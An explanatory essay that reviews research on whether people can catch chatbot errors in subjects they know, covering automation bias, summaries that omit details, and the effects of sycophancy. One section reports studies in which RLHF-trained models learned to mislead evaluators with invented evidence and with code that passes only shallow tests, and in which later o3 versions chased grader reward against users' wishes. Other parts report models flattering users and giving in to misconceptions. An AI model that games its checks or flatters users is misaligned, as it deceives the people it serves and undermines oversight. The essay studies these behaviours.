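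People can check a wrong answer and still accept it. Those without the chatbot solved only 46% of the puzzles, so many who worked through a puzzle to test the chatbot's answer would have made the same mistake. A comparison from the second experiment at least partly avoids this problem. With no time limit, participants solved 47% of the puzzles for which they had no chatbot. Those who used the chatbot at least twice solved only 20% when it was wrong. If these users were as good at puzzles as everyone else, more than half of those who could have solved a puzzle alone failed to do so after the chatbot gave them a wrong answer. They may have been slightly worse, since they reported enjoying effortful thinking less, but they scored the same as the others on a short intelligence test.

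Time pressure had no statistically significant effect on how well people told good advice from bad. With 30 seconds per puzzle, they followed 72% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. Without a limit, they followed 75% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones.

In the third experiment, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also rejected fewer right answers, 8% compared with 12%. This is encouraging for safeguarding, because it shows that people can get better at rejecting wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. But someone reading a chatbot's account of the Congress of Vienna doesn't immediately learn whether they were right to believe it.

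The puzzles need only arithmetic and care, so these experiments test whether people use an ability they already have, and provide little evidence about the value of knowing a subject. A historian reading about Napoleon may recognise an error without trying to, whereas anyone given the ball puzzle has to work out the price.

### Knowledge that goes unused

Research on memory suggests that people don't reliably recognize errors, even in subjects they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this in *From Words to Meaning* (1981), and psychologists now call it the Moses illusion. A common explanation is that readers check only whether a name roughly fits, rather than looking it up in memory. Moses fits because he is also an Old Testament figure whose story involves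 God and water, whereas few people would accept "Nixon" in the same question.

Chatbot errors often resemble the one in the Moses illusion, where many people asked how many animals Moses took on the ark fail to notice that it should be Noah. Because a language model predicts likely text, a wrong name or date will usually be closely related to the right one.

In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested whether expertise removes the illusion. They gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both fields and told them to watch for errors. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil (they were searching for gold, in California). The students caught more errors in their own field than in the other, but they still missed some in their own field, even when the wrong word was bold and underlined. This may be the closest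 existing study to a direct test of safeguarding, though the students had an advantage over chatbot users because they knew errors were coming and sometimes had them pointed out.

Familiarity can also make a false statement seem more believable, even to people who know the facts. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015), people rated false statements, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, as more likely to be true if they had read them earlier in the experiment. This happened even when a later test showed that they knew the correct answer. A user who asks a chatbot the same question three times and reads the same false answer each time may therefore become more inclined to believe it.

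One remedy is to answer the question oneself before reading the chatbot's reply, which makes one recall the relevant knowledge. This should work for a single date, but it is much less practical for a page of text, since nobody can predict which claims it will contain. The evidence for it is also mixed. In their first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues sorted participants by how they said they had used ChatGPT. About 59% relied on it heavily, mostly by pasting in the question and taking the answer, while 22% worked out their own answer and used ChatGPT to verify it. The researchers found no clear effect of these approaches on how well people did or how accurately they judged their scores.

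### Doctors who receive faulty advice

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, also affects professionals working in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

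When the suggestion was right, all groups gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating in 20% of cases, the moderately experienced in 25% and the very experienced in 45%. Experience therefore helped, but even the most experienced were wrong more often than not. The 45% is a rough figure because that group had only five radiologists. The opening run of ten good suggestions probably also made the radiologists less careful, but a chatbot that is right nine times in ten will often have the same effect on its users.

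Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial with a chatbot, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was sound, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Because only half of the cases contained errors, the drop in scores on those cases was probably about twice as large.

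These doctors satisfied the first premise about as well as anyone could, because they were working in their own profession and knew that AI makes mistakes. The trial doesn't show whether they failed to compare the advice with what they knew or compared it and were persuaded, since a well-argued wrong diagnosis can look like a colleague's second opinion.

### Whether judging a chatbot is a separate skill

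There is good evidence that expertise reduces the harm from AI errors but doesn't prevent it. The experienced radiologists and the graduate students both did better than people who knew less. Jung and colleagues review earlier experiments with other AI systems that also support this. Dikmen and Burns found that people who knew about lending had better-calibrated trust in an AI that advised on loans. In a study by Nourani and colleagues, experts adjusted their trust as they saw how well a system performed, while novices kept relying on it too much regardless of its accuracy. Inkpen and colleagues found that highly proficient users could generally tell when to follow the AI and when to override it.

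Jung and colleagues point out that in most of that research, people accepted or rejected one recommendation at a time. People can easily apply their knowledge when they have one claim to judge and one decision to make, but a chatbot's answer to an open question may contain twenty claims and require no decision.

Ximenes (2026), in *Co-Construction Blindness and Asymmetric Epistemic Vulnerability in Human-LLM Interaction*, rejects the idea that subject knowledge protects people. Ximenes argues that verifying a chatbot's output requires knowing how language models work, which is independent of expertise in any subject. The main example is Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist and sceptic. Despite a lifetime of practice at spotting bad arguments, he concluded after three days of conversation that Claude was conscious, and published an essay saying so in May 2026.

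Ximenes's claim seems too strong, though if it is right, the Greek students chose their boundary on the wrong basis. Someone who understands how language models work knows that an answer might be wrong, and perhaps which kinds of answer to suspect, but can't work out from this whether Napoleon left Elba in February or March. Dawkins is also an odd test case, because he was judging the chatbot's nature, for which there is no agreed standard, rather than the accuracy of what it told him about biology. Ximenes lists the independence of the two skills among the questions that researchers still need to test.

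The limited evidence supports a weaker version, in which both kinds of knowledge help. Yazan and colleagues measured what they call chatbot literacy by asking people how well they understood seven terms, such as "token" and "hallucination". People who scored higher were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, although they checked no more than others. The researchers suggest that these people are better at evaluating what they find. This result can be reconciled with the finding by Fernandes and colleagues that people with more technical knowledge assessed themselves less accurately, because someone can be better than average at catching a chatbot's errors and still overestimate how many they catch.

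### When the expert is wrong

A knowledgeable user can also reject a correct answer. Even the experts who write test questions for AI models sometimes get the answers wrong. A model that answers such a question correctly is then marked wrong, and people discover the error only if they investigate the disagreement.

If a chatbot is more accurate than an expert, then when only one of them is right, it is usually the chatbot. Suppose the expert is right 95% of the time on some kind of question, the chatbot is right 98% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 questions, the chatbot will be right and the expert wrong on 49, and the expert will be right and the chatbot wrong on 19. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the chatbot 72% of the time. An expert who always trusts their own answer would catch those 19 errors but also reject 49 correct answers.

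Most people who use a chatbot on subjects they know are probably less reliable than the expert in this example. When an answer conflicts with their memory, they have good reason to look the matter up, but not to reject the answer. Having to look things up makes checking much less convenient than relying on memory alone, but only for those answers.

People also reject right answers out of general suspicion, even when there is no conflict. When participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they were much less likely to accept its answer. The effect was almost as strong for right answers as for wrong ones. Their guesses about the chatbot's limits didn't match its accuracy closely enough to help them overall.

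### How many errors people catch

The figures below come from the studies that allow an estimate of both rates. For the radiologists, the detection rate is the share of cases with a wrong suggestion in which they still gave the right rating. This slightly understates how often they detected the error, because some may have rejected the suggestion and then chosen another wrong rating.

| Who was checking | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
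|---|---|---|
| Puzzle solvers, first experiment (Shaw and Nave) | 20% | 7% |
| Puzzle solvers with pay and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 42% | 8% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 20% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 25% | 19% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 45% | 18% |

When people don't look anything up, they probably catch somewhere between a fifth and a half of plausible errors, and they need expertise or strong motivation to reach the upper end. The 80% detection rate used in most of the decision model's examples therefore looks high.

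At these rates, checking from memory is worth little. In the decision model's first example, where the chatbot is right 90% of the time and a wrong answer loses 50, unchecked use is worth 4 per question. With the very experienced radiologists' rates, checked use is worth about 3.6, because they gain less by catching errors than they lose through discarded right answers and the effort of checking combined. With the rates of the puzzle solvers who had pay and feedback, it is worth about 4.4. If a wrong answer loses 500, both groups can expect to lose more than 20 per question and would do better not to use the chatbot. Nobody in the table comes close to the detection rate of about 85% needed to make the chatbot worth using at those stakes.

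Ordinary users may do better than this. The researchers chose errors meant to mislead, while chatbots sometimes make errors that are obvious to anyone in the field. A history teacher who doubts a date can also look it up, whereas a radiologist can't look up the correct reading of a mammogram. Some people know a narrow subject so well that they notice errors in it immediately, as Illingworth did with the invented 27%.

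There are also reasons to think people do worse outside these experiments. Between 30% and 50% of the advice in the experiments was wrong, and people who see an error once a month are probably less alert than people who see one every few minutes. Nobody seems to have measured how often people catch errors when they choose to ask a chatbot about their own subject and have no reason to expect a trap, though this is the rate that matters most here. Until someone does, users who keep to familiar subjects should probably assume that they miss at least half of the plausible errors they read, and should look up any claim where a mistake would have serious consequences.

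## Errors and influences that a knowledgeable user's check misses

An answer can mislead someone who checks every sentence in it and finds no error. In one trial, young people with type 2 diabetes took 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide a week, and over 26 weeks it controlled their blood sugar better than a placebo. The language model LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A doctor could compare that with what they know about diabetes and find no conflict. But the summary omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and it adds a claim about safety that isn't in the conclusion the model was summarising.

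### What a summary leaves out

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways of widening a claim: dropping the numbers or the group it applied to, changing a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a conclusion that was broad in one of these ways. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries did. Telling it not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the number to 80. The Claude models showed no significant tendency to widen claims, so the tendency is not inevitable in language models.

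People who write about science exaggerate too, but the experts who summarise articles for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch* did so less often than the language models. On the same 100 articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher for the models.

Peters and Chin-Yee used a strict standard, under which a summary could count as too broad because it changed a finding that coffee "did not" cause more irregular heartbeats into a statement that it "does not". They didn't assess whether the broader claims were true. They tested their newest models in March 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the test directly on later ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that the tendency persists. Language models rated broad scientific claims more highly than laypeople and experts did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred such claims for reporting science, while the human respondents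 clearly disliked them.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered structured questions about papers on microbes and cancer. Neither model invented or distorted anything across 75 answers, but they left out points that human experts had included, and the larger models left out more than the smaller ones. In the journal version, the researchers attributed most of these omissions to differences in emphasis or detail, not misunderstanding. The omissions may be harmless, but a user who checks answers for false statements wouldn't find out whether they are.

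To catch an omission, the user has to work from the source to the summary. For a medical trial, that means finding out who took part, how long it lasted and what the researchers compared the treatment with, then checking whether the summary reflects these details. Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that whether the reader can recover what a summary removes matters more than how much it removes. A link to the right passage lets a reader find the 26 weeks in a minute. Without one, the reader may not realise there was a time limit to look for. Spitale and Germani want AI literature tools to report both how much they removed and how recoverable it is.

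Comparing the summary with the abstract isn't always enough, because researchers sometimes present a disappointing trial as a success, a practice known as spin. A faithful summary of a slanted abstract will still match the abstract. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* cites a test in which 22 language models were more susceptible to spin than people are. To detect spin, the reader would have to check the trial's results, ideally for the outcome the researchers had said in advance they would measure.

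### Suggestions that change what seems important

A chatbot can also influence people who know enough to reject its bad suggestions. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026), a column in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*, describes a neuroscientist who asks AI for feedback on her grant proposals. She doesn't worry about its influence, because her "mind is active" while she reads the comments. Requarth accepts that she can tell when the science in a comment is wrong, but he thinks that noticing a change in one's overall sense of the problem is a different skill. For example, she might reject a chatbot's advice to double her sample and still spend the afternoon on sample size, when the proposal's real weakness is that nobody needs the experiment.

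His evidence that expertise doesn't bring this skill comes mostly from older research on bias. German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the roll influenced their choice. Estate agents with seven to nine years' experience relied on a manipulated asking price as heavily as students did and, unlike the students, mostly denied it. These findings are good reasons to doubt an expert who says they weren't influenced. But they concern the influence of single numbers, so they are little help in judging how far a chatbot's comments redirect someone's thinking.

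Requarth also goes too far when he cites the law-test experiments by Fernandes and colleagues to show that knowing about AI makes people's self-judgement worse. The experiments found only a weak correlation. He admits that nobody has run the study he most wants, which would track scientists using AI in their own field and look for changes in their thinking that they hadn't noticed. Until someone does, he would put the burden of proof on anyone who claims to be an exception. That seems a fair reason to expect some influence, but it doesn't establish how much.

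The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people write with an AI that completes their sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one side shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two later experiments with more than 2,500 people, on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. People who saw biased suggestions, including those who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without it. About three quarters of those who wrote with the AI called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and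 a disclaimer like ChatGPT's made little difference.

Changing one's mind after reading an argument isn't necessarily a mistake. One suggestion was that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, and an undecided person could reasonably give that some weight. A greater worry is that people were given only one side and mostly didn't notice. However, the researchers had deliberately biased the assistant, and the participants weren't specialists. A criminologist who has studied the death penalty for twenty years would probably change their view less.

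Fact-checking the suggestions wouldn't reveal this kind of influence, but a record of what the user thought beforehand might. Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of experiments, writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, so that he knows the original idea is his. A grant applicant could likewise list the proposal's three main weaknesses before asking for comments, and again afterwards. Comparing the two lists would show whether the applicant's view had changed, but they would still have to work out whether it had changed for a good reason.

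### When the chatbot agrees with a mistake

People rarely change an answer when a machine agrees with it. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI system's judgment. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Sticking with an answer because a machine agrees is reasonable if the machine reached its judgment independently, but much less so if the machine is a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to agree with whatever the user has told it.

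To calculate how much agreement is worth, suppose a user is right 70% of the time on some kind of yes-or-no question. They state their answer and ask for a second opinion 1,000 times. An independent source that is right 90% of the time will agree with 630 of the user's 700 right answers and 30 of their 300 wrong ones. When it agrees, the user is therefore right in 630 of 660 cases, or about 95%. The second row of the table is for a chatbot that echoes the user half the time and otherwise is as accurate as the independent source.

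| Second opinion | Agrees with right answers | Agrees with wrong answers | Chance the user is right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 90% accurate | 630 of 700 | 30 of 300 | 95% |
| Echoes the user half the time | 665 of 700 | 165 of 300 | 80% |
| Always echoes the user | 700 of 700 | 300 of 300 | 70% |

A user who mistakes the half-echoing chatbot for an independent source will feel 95% sure when it agrees, but will be wrong one time in five. Its disagreement is as informative as the independent source's, because it disagrees only when it isn't echoing, and the user is wrong in 79% of disagreements with either one. But it disagrees less often, so it flags 135 of the user's 300 mistakes, while the independent source flags 270.

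Echoing the user half the time means agreeing with 55% of the user's wrong answers, which is below the average found in a 2025 test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites this test, in which models from seven families agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average when a user wrote something like "I believe the answer is X". Newer models may do better.

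Batista and Griffiths also show that a chatbot can strengthen a mistake using only true examples. They asked 557 people to find the rule behind sequences of three numbers, which was that all three must be even. In each of three rounds, people saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right. The first sequence was 2-4-6, and GPT-5.1 supplied the later ones.

Someone who guesses that the rule is "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel encouraged. But the example is no evidence for the guess if the chatbot chose it because it fitted. It would be good evidence if the chatbot had picked at random from all sets of three even numbers, since a random set would be very unlikely to go up by two.

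Batista and Griffiths put this in mathematical form. After seeing some data d₀, a user gives each possible rule h a probability p(h | d₀), and picks a guess h* in line with those probabilities. The chatbot then draws its next example, d₁, from those that fit h*, and the user updates their beliefs as if the example had come from the real rule. Averaged over all the guesses and examples,

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

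So a large group of such users would get no closer to the truth, but each user becomes more certain of their own guess because they keep seeing examples that fit it. This happens even to unbiased users if they are wrong about how the chatbot picks its examples.

In the experiment, 5.9% of the people who used GPT-5.1 with its default behavior found the rule, and confidence in that group rose by 5.4 points out of 100. That was statistically equivalent to the result when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm people's guesses. When the sequences came from a fixed list of random even numbers instead, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points, though more people in that group dropped out before the final rating, which may have distorted the comparison. When the researchers told the chatbot to contradict people's guesses, 14.1% found the rule. Keeping a guess to oneself may therefore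 work better than asking for counterexamples, although nobody in the experiment chose to do either. Number puzzles also have much lower stakes than a belief about one's health or marriage.

### Flattery and personal disputes

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend has heard only one side of it, and the chatbot hears only their version. A strict safeguarder might still feel safe asking, because people know more than anyone else about their own lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. According to Stanford University (2026), the models endorsed harmful behaviour, including deceit and illegal acts, 47% of the time.

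The study also included three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues describe one in which 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who got a non-sycophantic one, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated the quality of its answers 9% higher.

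Ben Tappin objects in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that such experiments compare one chatbot with another, not with what users would have done otherwise. In one of them, the researchers told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The human answers behind the 49% figure came from advice columnists and strangers on Reddit, but most people would take a quarrel to a friend or spouse, who might flatter them even more than a chatbot does.

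Tappin is right that the study doesn't show that people are worse off for asking chatbots about their quarrels. Showing that would require knowing what chatbots are replacing, and there is little evidence on that so far. But his objection doesn't make the chatbot a better check. A loyal friend's agreement is also weak evidence that someone is right, but most people know to discount it. Requarth notes that participants in the *Science* study often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", so they apparently didn't discount the models' agreement.

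A chatbot may also correct a mistake and then take the correction back. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors in six subjects, from mathematics to economics. A simulated student stated a misconception, then pressed the tutor to agree by using irrelevant advanced jargon, claiming that their notes supported them, or begging not to be told they were wrong. Each model gave in about 14% of the time. GPT-5.2 gave in most often to pleas (18.1%) and appeals to notes (16.8%), while Claude gave in most often to irrelevant jargon (17.9%).

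The real rate may be higher. Two AI judges graded the replies. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed 98 replies that both judges had passed and found 10 in which the tutor had given in. If the same proportion held for all the replies that both judges passed, the overall rate would be about 23%. The students were simulated, so the results don't show that anyone learned less. But knowledgeable users have more jargon and better notes to argue with than beginners, and they are probably more willing to argue.

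The simplest way to keep a chatbot from echoing a user's view is not to reveal that view. A user can ask the question neutrally in a new conversation, or describe both sides of a quarrel without saying which is theirs. If the chatbot corrects them, they should look the point up before arguing. None of this helps if the chatbot and the user learned the same popular misconception from the same kind of book. Catching that error takes independent evidence, such as a measurement, an original document or, in a quarrel, perhaps the other person's account.

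### Forgetting where a claim came from

People can absorb a chatbot's false claim even when they have correct information to compare it with. *When Hallucinations Travel* describes two preregistered studies, with 295 and 242 participants, in which people made a choice about medication. Everyone read the same standard information and then an AI reply with hallucinations whose severity varied by group. The more serious hallucinations changed how people understood a risk and how they weighed how soon a medication works against how long it lasts. They also left people more confused about which claims had come from the AI.

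The confusion was greatest for an invented explanation of cause and effect. This is plausible, because an explanation ties other facts together and quickly feels like one's own reasoning. In the second study, people talked through their decision aloud. Those who had seen more serious hallucinations used more of the AI's false content, evaluated it less critically and relied less on the original information. The hallucinations had more limited effects on what people later passed on and how they reflected on the decision.

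Other experiments suggest that people lose track of what came from a machine. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that, after allowing for guesses, people who recognised an idea from an earlier session remembered whether it was theirs or the AI's only 39% of the time, compared with 62% for longer pieces of text. When the AI had supplied the idea and the person had then written it up alone, people did worse than chance at saying whose idea it was. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot inserted small falsehoods into a conversation. Users formed more false memories and kept fewer correct ones.

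Learning from chatbots could gradually undermine epistemic safeguarding, because a user's knowledge is no longer an independent check once some of it has come from a chatbot. A history teacher who in March absorbs a chatbot's false explanation of Napoleon's escape from Elba may use it in September to confirm the same error. Contrary evidence may not fully correct such errors. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions. No study seems to have followed users long enough to measure how much of their knowledge a chatbot replaces.

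Checking from memory can't catch this error, because the memory itself is wrong. The user needs a written record of where each claim came from, or has to go back to the original document. The people choosing a medication could have looked in the standard information for a line supporting each of their reasons, and they would have found none for an invented mechanism.

### Answers that training has fitted to the check

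Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that would get high ratings. If the raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both. Users' preference for flattery also raises the ratings of sycophantic answers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that training can make a model's errors harder for people to catch. They trained small models to answer questions about a long passage and to write programs, and paid people to judge the results, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the share that were correct hardly rose. In one version of the reading task, people caught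 59% of the wrong answers before training and only 35% afterwards.

In a pilot of the programming task, people checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote faulty programs that still passed the tests people thought of. Its code was harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. On the reading task, the model learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. The researchers had not set out to train a deceptive model. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers designed the programming reward to imitate a hurried check.

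More recent research suggests that long training can make a model more responsive to whatever scores it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its training. They gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about what the grader, the process that scores a model's answers, would reward. When those beliefs conflicted with what users or developers wanted, later versions more often did what they believed would be rewarded. These versions had received no safety training, so the results don't show how OpenAI's public chatbot behaves.

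A model that pleases its grader will be right wherever the grader can recognise a right answer. Where the grader can judge only how good an answer looks, a pleasing answer can still be wrong, and on many of those questions an ordinary user couldn't tell either.

A check is most likely to catch such errors if it differs from those used in the chatbot's training. For a program, that could mean testing very large numbers as well as the obvious inputs. For a question about a text, it means reading the passage before the chatbot's argument about it. A user with an hour to check twenty answers might do better to pick two at random and examine them thoroughly than to spend three minutes on each. They would miss most individual errors, but learn how often answers that look right are wrong.

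### Harms that have nothing to do with accuracy

Some harms don't depend on the answer. A manager who pastes an employee's sick note into a chatbot to ask about leave rules has given the employee's medical details to an outside company, even if the answer is perfect. Epistemic safeguarding doesn't prevent this and may increase the risk, because people often hold the most confidential material in the field they know best. A doctor who asks only about medicine is more likely to type in a patient's details than one who asks only about gardening. A useful check, before asking, is whether the user would be allowed to send the same text to a stranger.

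Chatbots can also affect people's moods and relationships, sometimes for the better. Tappin describes an experiment in which 15 minutes of conversation with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as talking to an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone didn't reduce it. The experiment had no comparison with seeing friends or family. Someone worried about these effects could record for a few weeks how much time they spend with the chatbot and what they would otherwise have done.

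## What the strategy costs a learner

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, written in the early fourth century BC, Socrates and a young aristocrat called Meno try to define virtue and fail. When Socrates proposes that they keep looking, Meno asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, and how they would recognise it if they found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which people have no need to search for what they already know and can't search for what they don't, because they wouldn't know what to look for.

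Epistemic safeguarding limits what learners can gain from a chatbot when memory is their only check, because the more of an answer they can confirm, the less they learn from it. Suppose three students ask when Napoleon left Elba. Anna remembers that it was 26 February 1815, so she can check the answer but learns nothing from it. Ben has no idea, so he would learn something from a right answer but would accept a wrong one just as readily. Clara remembers only that it was early in 1815. She would reject "1813" and learn the exact day from a right answer, but she would also believe "26 January".

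The Greek students who hoped to get new knowledge from ChatGPT would therefore get little of it if they kept strictly to familiar topics.

Socrates' own solution is that the soul learned everything before birth and only needs reminding. To demonstrate this, he questions an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with sides of two feet and asks for a square with twice the area. The boy first doubles the sides, which gives 16 square feet instead of 8, and then tries sides of three feet, which gives 9. Socrates then draws a square on the diagonal of the original, and the boy counts the triangles in it and agrees that it has the right area.

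Few people now accept the theory about the soul, but the boy's success suggests a simpler way out of the dilemma, which is that a person can know how to test an answer without knowing the answer. The boy knew that the area had to be 8, and he could check it by counting.

### Checking what one doesn't know yet

A student who can't solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 can ask a chatbot for the solutions, get 2 and 3, and put each back into the equation: 4 − 10 + 6 = 0 and 9 − 15 + 6 = 0. Running code or checking a proof by computer can likewise confirm work the student couldn't have produced. But substitution confirms only the solutions, so a student can copy out twenty correct pairs, check them all, and still not know how to solve a quadratic equation.

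A learner can use outside sources to check almost anything that a textbook covers. Often the learner should start with the textbook, but beginners may not know what to look up. Someone who wonders why some quadratic equations seem to have no solution can describe the puzzle to a chatbot in their own words, learn that the relevant term is "discriminant", and find it in the book's index. If the chatbot explained the term badly, the learner can then correct the mistake by reading the book.

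A learner can also move outwards in small steps, so that each new claim connects with something they already know. Checking matters more here than for isolated facts, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If each step has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, ten steps will all be right only 35% of the time. Suppose the learner checks each step in a way that catches 80% of errors and rejects 5% of right answers, as in the decision model's first example. About 97.7% of the steps they accept will be right, and the chance that all ten are right rises to 79%.

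### Just beyond what one can do alone

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that learning happens mainly at the edge of what a child can do. He wanted teachers to aim at the zone of proximal development, which he defined as the distance between what a child can do alone and what the same child can do with help from an adult or a more capable classmate. In his example, two children solve problems at the level of an average eight-year-old. With some help, one reaches the level of a twelve-year-old and the other only that of a nine-year-old. A test of what they can do alone would rate them as equals, but the first child is ready to learn much more.

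A chatbot could act as the more capable helper, but learners who ask only about what they can check from memory will mostly stay on material they have already mastered, short of the zone of proximal development. They can work in a little of the zone, because people can check some answers they couldn't have produced, as the boy in the *Meno* did. If they also accept textbooks and experiments as checks, they can work in much more of it.

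The Greek students seem to have entered the zone anyway when they asked ChatGPT to re-explain things they half understood. That is a sensible use of a chatbot, but what they already knew was a weak check on its explanations.

For example, a student may not see why a quadratic equation can have two solutions. A chatbot might explain that a ball thrown upwards passes a window twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. This is a good explanation, but the student could easily conclude that there are always two solutions, when in fact there is no real solution if the window is too high for the ball to reach. The student wouldn't notice the mistake by comparing the explanation with what they knew before.

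### What a strict safeguarder gives up

An experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gives a rough idea of what a learner gives up. It gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay about it. The students rated their knowledge of the topic at 1.5 out of 10 on average, so someone following the strategy strictly wouldn't have asked a chatbot about it. All the students got the same introductory reading, but only a randomly assigned group could use AI.

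Without AI, students' average score on a short test rose from 30.6% before the session to 56.3% after it. Access to AI added another 6.7 percentage points, and a week later the students who had been allowed to use it were still 5.1 points ahead. On the first day, then, students without AI improved about four fifths as much as those with it. A student who avoids chatbots on new subjects can still learn by reading, and gives up what a chatbot would add.

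The 6.7 points are an average over everyone who was allowed to use AI, including the third or so who didn't. For those who did, Contractor and Reyes estimate a gain of 10 points. But students with access to AI were more likely to cheat on the first test, and that could account for up to a third of the effect. The topic matters too, since people have written a great deal about blockchain and a chatbot might teach it better than Portuguese tenancy law.

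Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates of AI's effect on learning from 13 other randomised experiments. The average was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out students' scores are). That is fairly large for education, where a review of 747 trials of all kinds found a median effect of 0.10. But the results varied widely, and in some experiments students who had used AI learned less than those who hadn't.

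### Who pays most

A rule that limits people to subjects they know is most restrictive for people who know little. A sixteen-year-old struggling in most subjects can ask a chatbot about almost nothing, while a history teacher can still ask about history and can probably find a colleague to ask about chemistry.

How much a learner loses also depends on what other help is available. Contractor and Reyes compare the effect of AI access in their experiment, 0.27 standard deviations, with an average of 0.29 for structured tutoring by people. A student whose parents pay for a tutor may lose nothing by avoiding chatbots, but one who has no tutor and shares a teacher with thirty others may have nobody else to ask in the evening.

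Whether beginners would gain much by asking anyway is less clear. *AI Meets the Classroom* is the most discouraging study on this point. Through a field study and two preregistered laboratory experiments, *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) reports that language models helped students who had more prior knowledge and harmed the learning of those who had less. Contractor and Reyes found something similar when they divided students by grades and admission-test scores. The weakest quarter gained only about 0.05 standard deviations, while most of the others gained several times as much. (Grades measure general ability, though, and almost none of these students knew the topic.)

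*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) reports that in a data science course, students with technical experience did better than novices on a timed task when neither group had AI, but the gap disappeared when both had it. When students had ample time, the experienced ones seemed to benefit more from AI.

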